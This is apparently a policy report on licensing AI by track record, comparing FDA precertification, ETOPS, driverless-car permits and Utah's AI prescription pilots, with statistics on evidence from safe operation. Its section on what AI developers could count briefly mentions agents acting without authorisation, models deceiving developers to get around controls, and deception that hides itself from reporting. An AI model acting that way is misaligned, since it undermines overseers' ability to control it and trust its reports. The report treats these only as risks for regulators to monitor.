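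That is very different from the original plan, which would have let a Level 2 company launch type II products without any review. Lenz suggested that FDA may have confirmed that products in the middle risk class need review before sale, however good their makers are.

The AI equivalents of those two reviews would be tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack. A developer's good procedures make the model more likely to pass, but the regulator would still have to test the model to find out.

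### Legal obstacles and evidence

Many of the pilot's problems were legal. FDA had no power to waive the reviews that Congress required, so it confined formal use of the new approach to the De Novo route, which suited few of the nine companies' products. A De Novo decision also sets rules for a whole category of device, so any special conditions written for a pilot company would have applied to competitors' equivalent products, including those of companies that FDA had never appraised. FDA also could not make participants hand over information that the law didn't already require, and although they volunteered a lot, they provided it in different forms.

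FDA concluded that the plan was impractical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation.

Congress could remove all of these obstacles, so they are not reasons to doubt the idea itself. An AI licensing law could let the regulator demand data from every developer and waive reviews for some. The missing criteria were a design mistake that a second attempt could avoid. But the need for product-specific reviews would remain even if the regulator had every legal power it wanted.

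The evidence that regulators need to review products is mostly the judgement of FDA's own staff, after a pilot with nine volunteer companies and a few devices. They know the subject well, but an agency that reviews products may be inclined to think such reviews necessary. FDA also assumed from the start that companies with good, consistent processes make safe software. The pilot was too small to test this by comparing how often products from well-run and badly run companies hurt patients, which is the most important evidence for deciding whether to license by track record.

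### The critics and a defender

Three Democratic senators, Patty Murray, Elizabeth Warren and Tina Smith, questioned the pilot in 2018. In a letter quoted by MedTech Dive, they objected that it relied heavily on software design standards and data gathered after sale to shorten or eliminate the review before sale. They asked which laws allowed the FDA to do this and whether it would need new powers to precertify companies outside a pilot.

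An FDA spokesperson replied that the agency remained committed to oversight that keeps digital health products safe and effective. In the plan it published the following January, FDA acknowledged that it might need new powers to carry out the full programme. It also promised that products from precertified companies would meet the same legal standards as other products.

Silverman's *Digital Health Precertification* describes the decision to use De Novo as a response to the letter. If so, the way FDA addressed the senators' legal complaint left the agency with too few products to find out whether their safety concern was right. Lenz and colleagues, writing on a law firm's blog during the pilot, had also worried that FDA might be unable to validate the programme, and FDA's account of its limited testing largely supports their concern.

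Silverman, who used to run the FDA office that enforces device rules, still thinks precertification is a good idea. Software changes constantly, and Silverman argues that a review system built around fixed designs slows improvements. Silverman faults FDA for winning over companies, technology firms and patient groups while neglecting Congress, which alone could provide the necessary powers. Silverman also writes that Congress didn't know about the pilot, but the same article cites a letter from senators that seems to contradict this.

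This convincingly explains why the pilot stayed small, but it leaves out FDA's finding that company appraisals can't replace product reviews, which is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to revive the idea. FDA passed the work to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a private body it sponsors. Silverman expected no quick action from Congress, which had other device legislation to deal with first.

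### Approving changes in advance

FDA still reviews AI devices one at a time. It cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It now handles frequent updates through "predetermined change control plans". A company describes its planned updates and can then make them without a new submission each time, as the radiology company Harrison.ai explains in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*.

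For example, a company whose software looks for tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner and specify the accuracy the new version must reach before release. The FDA would judge the plan once and wouldn't need to assess the company's culture.

This achieves part of what Pre-Cert was meant to do, but the permission is tied to the product rather than the company, so even an experienced company needs a new plan for its next device, and a newcomer can get one for its first. An AI regulator could use the same method for routine updates to a model, which would also reduce arguments about when an update becomes a "new model". It would be much less useful for a new generation of models, because a plan can cover only foreseen changes.

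### A second attempt to reward past approval

A company-based exemption came up again in October 2025, when Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the exemption would have covered four types of device that detect, diagnose or triage disease in medical images. To qualify, a manufacturer would have needed at least one earlier clearance for such a device, and for triage software, that clearance had to be for triage software too.

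Under Harrison.ai's petition to FDA, qualifying companies would have carried out studies after launch instead of filing new submissions for expanded capabilities, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. FDA received more than 45 comments and refused the petition on April 1, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most of the comments opposed the petition.

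FDA's reasons, which Carey quotes at length, bear directly on track-record licensing. FDA argued that a clearance doesn't prove that a company is good at developing such devices, or even that it has experience with the processes used to develop the cleared one. The company may, for instance, have bought the product from someone else. A clearance also doesn't show that the company would follow the same processes next time, or that those processes would suit a different disease. Software that finds suspicious spots needs different tests from software that scores how likely a spot is to be cancer.

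FDA also looked at every device it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put each of those submissions on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the company's performance testing methods or results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

This is useful evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes that a product review can catch, but weaker evidence that experience makes no difference. Because FDA put every submission on hold, the figure doesn't show whether experienced companies had fewer or less serious problems than newcomers. FDA eventually cleared all of these devices, so the companies must have resolved the problems to its satisfaction.

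A single clearance also provides much less evidence than a track-record licence would use. It shows that a company once satisfied a reviewer, whereas the licence would depend on what happened after release. But FDA doubted that companies could gather that information reliably. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. FDA replied that the right answer for a patient may not be known until after a wrong result has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software raised a false alarm. A product could therefore build a clean record while making errors that nobody had traced to it.

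The petition would also have let companies assess their own risks and decide what studies were enough, with no way for FDA to evaluate each plan. A stricter version could fix that and require several years of good results instead of one clearance. FDA's objection that success with one kind of device may not carry over to another would still apply.

### Generative AI devices

FDA is considering new rules for devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. In a discussion paper released on August 18, FDA (2026) asks for views on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions, including some about a "competency-based approach" to evaluation before sale. This approach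 concerns the device's competence, not the company's.

According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), one idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty about a device's risks and benefits before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Pre-Cert offered a similar tradeoff, but only to companies that had passed an appraisal.

A separate pilot called TEMPO already allows something like this. In July, FDA (2026) announced the first manufacturer selected for it. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondhand account of reporting by the health news site STAT, describes the government as letting companies offer medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later. On that description, TEMPO lets a company build a track record with a product rather than rewarding it for one it already has.

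Scott Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when Pre-Cert began, has proposed separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts it interviewed support the plan. The plan would treat a model differently based on the kind of institution that built it, not on the safety record of that institution's earlier models.

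The August paper also raises the possibility that a frontier developer could give FDA a confidential file about its general-purpose model, for use in reviews of medical products built on that model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, however good the developer's record was.

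## Where do operators already earn wider rights in stages?

The FDA looked for a way to trust companies but still ended up reviewing their products. Some other regulators have been more modest. They give one product a narrow permission, watch how it performs, and widen the permission if it does well. Twin-engine airliners have gained ocean routes this way since the 1980s. California issues permits for driverless vehicles in stages, and Utah is trying a similar method with AI systems that prescribe medicine.

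### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if both fail, the crew has to glide. American regulators have therefore long limited how far from a runway such a plane may fly. In 1953 they set the limit at 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, at the plane's speed with one engine out, according to *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for airlines.

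By the 1980s jet engines had become much more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine planes between the United States and Europe. The FAA let them go farther from an airport if they could show that the engines rarely stopped in flight. The scheme is called ETOPS, originally short for "extended twin-engine operations".

| Maximum time from an airport | Starting year | Current limit on engine shutdowns, per 1,000 engine-hours |
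|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | No ETOPS limit |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 2007 (general rule) | 0.01 |

FAA (2007), the notice that turned the guidance into binding rules, mentions two other, smaller steps: a 75-minute limit for the Caribbean in 1977 and a 207-minute limit for the North Pacific in 2000.

The first approval covers a combination of aircraft type and engine type. Under the standard method in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, that combination must accumulate 250,000 engine-hours of service across all airlines worldwide. Thirty twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day would take nearly 14 months. The FAA can accept fewer hours, partly based on experience with another aircraft, but a significant portion of the experience must come from the new one.

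The fleet's average shutdown rate over the past 12 months must then be within the limit. At a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would have about 12 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, and at 0.02 it would have five. An engine shutdown is a good example of a precursor event because it is usually harmless and happens often enough to count, unlike the loss of both engines.

A rough calculation shows why the limits on engine shutdowns tighten as the distance grows. Suppose a flight lasts ten hours and the engines fail independently. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance of losing one engine during the flight is about 1 in 1,000. The chance that the other then stops during a two-hour diversion is about 1 in 10,000, so both fail on about one flight in 10 million. If the rate is 0.02 and the diversion takes three hours, both fail on about one flight in 42 million. The risk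 is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the shutdown rate, so a plane that meets the stricter limit can fly farther from an airport and still be less likely to lose both engines.

Engines fail most often during takeoff and climb, when an airport is close, so the average failure rate overstates the danger over an ocean. But one mistake by a mechanic could stop both engines, which raises the risk, so the 2007 rule also limits doing the same maintenance job on both at once.

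Even with few shutdowns, a manufacturer whose fleet hasn't reached the target rate must find the cause of each one and show that it has an effective fix, unless it can't identify a cause or a fix isn't technically feasible. A combination with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get 120-minute approval only with a list of fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. It normally must fly under the 120-minute limit for a year before it can move up to 180 minutes.

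The airline needs its own approval as well, so a careless airline can't qualify on its planes' good record alone. It normally has to fly the same aircraft and engine for a year before it may start 120-minute flights, and then fly those for a year before 180-minute ones. It can shorten the wait by proving its procedures in other ways. The FAA also checks its maintenance, crew training and flight planning.

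After approval, the FAA keeps monitoring the world fleet's shutdown rate. If the rate goes above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can then order repairs or withdraw the approval. Because the FAA has discretion, a bad year doesn't automatically send a fleet back to the 60-minute limit.

ETOPS has a good record. Twin-engine planes made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives the ETOPS requirements much of the credit. That is plausible, since manufacturers had to fix the causes of shutdowns to get the longer routes, but engines were improving anyway and no comparable fleet flew without the rules.

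### Why the Boeing 777 didn't have to wait

A new aircraft has no service record, so under the usual method its first customers couldn't fly it on long ocean routes. While developing the 777, Boeing asked the FAA to grant the plane ETOPS approval and its basic safety certificate on the same day. The FAA had no procedure for this and wrote one in 1994.

The Federal Register (2003) lists five elements that together replaced service experience:

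- designing the plane for reliability;
- applying lessons from earlier aircraft;
- extra tests;
- demonstrated reliability;
- a system for tracking problems and resolving them.

The FAA considered none of these sufficient alone. The tests included 3,000 simulated flights for each engine type and 1,000 flight cycles for a complete aircraft. Passing them made the 777 design eligible for 180-minute routes, but each airline still needed its own approval.

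The tests caught fewer problems than they could have. The engine makers took the engines apart afterwards, although the FAA hadn't required it, but they recorded some unusual wear as minor, so nobody had to investigate how it might develop. Some of the same conditions later appeared in service and caused shutdowns or diversions. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the 777's early engine problems, and it made a full teardown and analysis compulsory.

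AI developers also find odd behaviour in tests before release and have to decide whether it matters. A regulator could copy the FAA's correction fairly easily by requiring developers to work out what each oddity might lead to, instead of just recording it.

The 777's procedure has since become a standard option called Early ETOPS. Another option combines the two methods: a manufacturer does most of the Early ETOPS work and the fleet flies 15,000 engine-hours, or 6% of the usual amount.

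Under the federal rules for Early ETOPS, a manufacturer must review relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and show what it has done to prevent them on the new one. A long history therefore gives the company more problems to address, whereas under the hypothetical three-tier licence, a developer with a clean history would face fewer questions. The FAA's approach seems better suited to AI because it uses what a developer has learned from its old models without assuming that the new one will be as safe.

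### Driverless vehicles in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless vehicles in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver who can take over, then tests with nobody at the wheel, and then applies to offer a commercial service. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28 that require at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which the state had previously barred.

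The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, its software and its operations.

The distances are modest. An average American driver covers 50,000 miles in about four years, which is far too little to reveal much about fatal crashes. Fifty test cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in ten days. The mileage requirements also measure only exposure. The announcement gives no maximum crash rate, so the DMV's decision must depend mostly on the safety case and its own judgement of the test results. ETOPS, by contrast, has both a minimum number of hours and a maximum failure rate.

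Once a service is running, the company must report crashes, miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Most of these are precursor events. The police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies must then direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.

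If safety requires it, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, operating area, vehicle speed or the weather its vehicles drive in. It could therefore demote a company by one small step. A fleet that does badly in fog, for example, could lose the right to drive in fog and keep its other rights.

### How Cruise lost its permits

The experience of Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, shows why smaller steps are desirable. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, let Cruise charge for driverless trips throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

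On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day to show them video of the crash. According to the DMV, the footage it saw ended with the car's first stop, and it learned about the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had internet trouble, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the national road safety agency.

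On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it fell from the top stage to the bottom one in a day. The suspension had no fixed length. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

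The DMV demoted Cruise 22 days after the crash, even though its cars had by then driven millions of miles without anyone at the wheel. In OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, by contrast, a site with high injury rates could stay for up to six years. Every car in Cruise's fleet ran similar software, so a fault in one was probably a fault in all of them. A regulator therefore has good reason to react more strongly to one incident in an AI fleet than to one incident involving a human driver.

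Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits. A rule that treated driverless cars as a single category would have grounded both companies or neither.

The case also shows the risk of relying on a company's own records. Without the other agency, the DMV might have taken much longer to learn the worst fact about the crash. An AI regulator would face a similar risk if it relied only on developers' reports, and it should probably treat a misleading report at least as seriously as the incident itself.

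### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain state rules so a company can test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement to do this for Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* describes this as the first test of AI making clinical decisions autonomously with the usual rules suspended.

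A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI then checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled drugs, but its list of 191 medicines includes blood thinners and antidepressants.

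The signed contract, published under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), loosens oversight in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

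Accounts of these phases differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post about the pilot, counts 250 requests in each group of medicines rather than 250 patients overall. The contract's list sorts the medicines into at least nine groups, so counting by group would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone. If the count is by patient, the first phase could end before the AI had received any requests for many of the drugs. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so a later change might explain the discrepancy.

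The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a human, but it doesn't set the results required to move to the next phase. The state has said only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on. FDA's precertification pilot had the same weakness, because it had many measures but no standard for what results were good enough.

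Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection from the licensing rules. Injured patients can sue even while the agreement is in force, because the state waived only its own enforcement of those rules.

### The first results and the doctors' objections

After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents in an update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence that the service helped patients.

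On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight, and said they had learned of the pilot only after it had started. The state refused the next day, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the service was already safe because a doctor still approved every renewal.

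That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly concerned about what would follow. The board is only advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Results from the first five months came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate.

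Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% figure as its rate of agreement with doctors, but 91% is the better measure, because the 97% includes cases that only one of the two doctors approved.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case using information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not have known about it. The state has started an independent review, which could correct for the doctors' link to the company. To find missed symptoms, though, someone would have to question the patients again or follow what happened to them.

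In the remaining 28% of cases, the AI sent the patient to a doctor, who found this overcautious 31% of the time. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, but the state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reports.

More recent figures suggest that the AI handles only a minority of requests from start to finish. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic relayed. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The original agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on December 1.

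### More pilots, and a draft law

Utah has approved several similar pilots. Legion has a 12-month agreement to renew mental-health medicines. Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's because it can issue a first prescription, though only for topical acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

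Nolla needs fewer supervised patients than Doctronic even though its AI does more. This is reasonable if the state sets the numbers by how much harm a mistake could do, since a wrong acne cream is less dangerous than a wrong dose of blood thinner. Nolla also can't treat severe acne or choose a treatment outside an approved set.

A company called August has permission for routine renewals, and Expect Fitness has permission to design pelvic floor therapy plans, but neither had started by October 8. The three pilots Utah approved that autumn could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Officials have also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

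Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

On November 24 the office and a state legislator published a draft law for 2027. As Nonalgorithmic explains, an AI system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision could operate only under one of these temporary agreements. Checking decisions afterwards, or checking a sample, would not count as meaningful review. Doctronic's second and third phases rely on such checks.

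The draft therefore has no permanent top tier. A system could pass through all three phases without harming anyone and still need a temporary agreement to keep working. That makes sense while the state is learning, but a company with years of good results will eventually ask for permanent permission, and the legislature will have to grant it or explain why not. The draft would also make whoever controls such a system liable for malpractice like a human provider, so they would take on more legal risk as the system gained more freedom.

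### Comparing the three

| | Twin-engine airliners | Driverless vehicles in California | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator looks at | Engine shutdowns and their causes | A safety case and test results | Agreement with doctors, complaints and harm to patients |
| Exposure | 250,000 engine-hours | 50,000 miles per phase for cars, 500,000 for trucks | 250 patients, then 1,000 |
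| What good results earn | Routes farther from an airport | Driving without a safety driver, then commercial service | Later and less frequent review |
| What the operator can lose | ETOPS approval | Its permits, or the right to drive in some places or conditions | The whole agreement |

Only ETOPS has a published failure rate for each step, so an airline or manufacturer can work out in advance whether it will qualify, and the FAA would find it hard to favour one company. The FAA could set such a rate because it knew which failure mattered and had decades of data on how often it happened. California and Utah regulate newer technology and rely more on judgement.

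In all three schemes, the operator builds its record under conditions that can limit the damage from a failure. The plane stays near an airport, the car has a safety driver, and a doctor signs the prescription. This works best for engines, because an engine runs much the same over land as over an ocean. But a safety driver or doctor may prevent mistakes that would have happened without them, so the regulator has to count interventions as well as injuries.

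The rights are also narrow. Boeing's success with earlier planes didn't exempt the 777 from testing. A robotaxi company that wants to run trucks in California faces a separate requirement of 500,000 miles per phase. Doctronic's agreement covers renewals of listed drugs and excludes everything else on its website. Each regulator could say what counted as a good result because it had first defined the use. A frontier developer's model might both write software and answer medical questions, and a long record in one use would be weak evidence about the other.

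An AI regulator could copy these schemes by widening a developer's rights for one use at a time. It might let a coding agent suggest changes to a program at first, then make changes that a person approves, and later make them without approval. The agent's good record would not earn wider rights for the developer's chatbot. This approach would be more limited than the firm-wide track-record licence and would require far more decisions by the regulator, but the regulator would have evidence about the specific product and use it was approving.

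Updates would still be a problem. ETOPS approval specifies the aircraft's configuration, maintenance and procedures, so the FAA knows which plane the record belongs to. Doctronic's plan provides for regular updates to the system but doesn't require an updated version to start again at the first of its three phases. By the time the AI prescribes alone, it may differ from the version that doctors checked on the first 250 patients.

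## How much safe operation does it take to show that a system is safe?

Once Doctronic's AI has served 250 patients, the company's agreement with Utah lets the AI renew prescriptions before a doctor has looked at them. California requires a robotaxi company to drive 50,000 test miles in each phase. A system could complete either test without incident and still be quite dangerous.

### The rule of three

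Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a failure-free run, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit.

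This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have performed an operation more than 30 times without yet seeing a particular complication.

For Doctronic, 250 patients without harm would rule out only harm rates above 1.2%. An AI that harmed one patient in 100 on average would still have an 8% chance of getting through the first phase without harming anyone.

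For a robotaxi, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 6 per 100,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 0.19 reported crashes per 100,000 miles, so a car that crashed ten times as often as people do would have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash.

The rule's upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on how much a system has been used. If two AI models are equally safe and neither has failed, the limit is 0.3% for one with a thousand uses and 0.0003% for one with a million. A regulator that ranked developers by these limits would mostly be ranking them by size. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare options may mix methods and reach incoherent assessments.

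### Miles without a death

The rarer a harm is, the longer a system must operate without causing it to show that the system is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates this for road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

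Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injury rates are much easier to compare because injuries are more common, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence.

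By carrying paying passengers, Waymo has now reached the mileage that RAND thought was out of reach for a test fleet. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

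Some of the city figures are weaker than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three cities, because it had none there. The rule of three separates them:

| City | Miles driven | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

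The record is clearly better than the human rate in Los Angeles and narrowly better in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its data also come from city streets rather than motorways, and from places with little snow.

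Outsiders can do these calculations only because Waymo publishes its mileage. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, national rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and other companies don't volunteer their mileage. An AI regulator that collected incident reports without usage figures could not calculate incident rates either.

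Waymo decides whether each software release is safe enough before deploying it, using tests and a safety case rather than this record. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked. If the company with the best record in its field still evaluates every release, a regulator should hesitate to accept a much more limited record in place of such an evaluation.

### Counting engine shutdowns

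Because disasters are rare, the FAA counted engine shutdowns instead. A fleet with a shutdown rate exactly at the limit for 120-minute routes would have about 12 shutdowns in the usual 250,000 engine-hours, and one at the 180-minute limit would have five. With only five shutdowns, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to a little over twice as high, but the FAA still gets an estimate it can compare with a target.

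Suppose the FAA had instead waited to see whether any plane lost both engines. Twin-engine planes making ten-hour flights would accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in 12,500 flights. If none lost both engines, the rule of three would exclude only double-failure rates above about 1 in 4,200 flights. The earlier rough calculation from the shutdown rate put the risk at about 1 in 10 million flights. To demonstrate that directly, airlines would have to make 30 million flights without a double failure.

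The extra precision comes from knowing how the precursor event leads to the disaster. The rough calculation assumed that engines fail independently. If 1% of shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both, planes would lose both engines on about one flight in 100,000. That rate is 100 times the earlier estimate, even though the number of shutdowns would be almost the same. The FAA understood engines well enough to look for shared causes and write rules against them.

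The ratio of small failures to large ones can also differ between systems. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo has about 60. Part of the gap may be because Waymo reports minor injuries more completely. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones instead of three. For another system, the same method could as easily predict too few.

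### What an AI developer could count

AI developers have plenty of small failures to count, but it is harder to infer from them the risk of the disasters that a licence is meant to prevent.

| Event a developer could report | Harm it might lead to | What a regulator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard lets through a request for help with a dangerous pathogen | A biological attack | How many such people have the intent, skill and materials to go further |
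| An agent does something that nobody authorised | Loss of control of a model | How often a small overstep becomes one that people can't reverse |
| An intruder gets into the company's network | Theft of a model's weights | How many other barriers protect the weights |
| A model misleads its user about a routine task | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Whether the same tendency causes both |

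Unauthorised actions by agents seem the most promising to count, because a small overstep and a dangerous one may have the same cause, and agents do enough work for the developer to count the small ones. But nobody has an equivalent of the engine calculation for estimating the probability of a disaster from a thousand small oversteps.

For biological attacks, the link is much weaker. Most of the steps after a bad answer happen where the developer can't see them. People also look for ways around safeguards and share what they find. Unlike engine failures, safeguard failures can therefore become more common after someone publishes a method, so a low failure rate one month may be a poor guide to the next.

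Deception is also difficult to track by counting reports, because a model that became better at hiding its behaviour would be reported less often. The count could therefore fall even as the model became more dangerous.

These counts would still be worth collecting. A sudden rise would be a good reason to investigate or pause a promotion, even if the regulator couldn't say how much the risk had grown. A low count is weaker evidence of safety until someone shows how small failures relate to large ones.

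### When the software changes

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few for each one. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the latest release.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) is the classic treatment of the problem. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and small changes in a program or its input can alter its behaviour abruptly. An engineer can usually predict roughly what strengthening a beam will do, but a programmer often can't do the same for a change in code.

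They calculated how far a clean run supports a prediction about the same program. For someone who starts with no other information, the chance that a program that has run for T hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

T / (T + t)

If a tester who knows nothing else about a system sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds are even that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The same tester would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

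This formula also shows why a sudden expansion is risky. Suppose a model has handled a million conversations without a serious incident. On the same pessimistic assumptions, it has a 95% chance of getting through the next 50,000 without one, but only a 1% chance of getting through the next 100 million. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops a method for expanding in stages, in which early operation is limited enough to contain the risk and its results support the next stage. A licence could similarly cap how many people a new model may reach at first.

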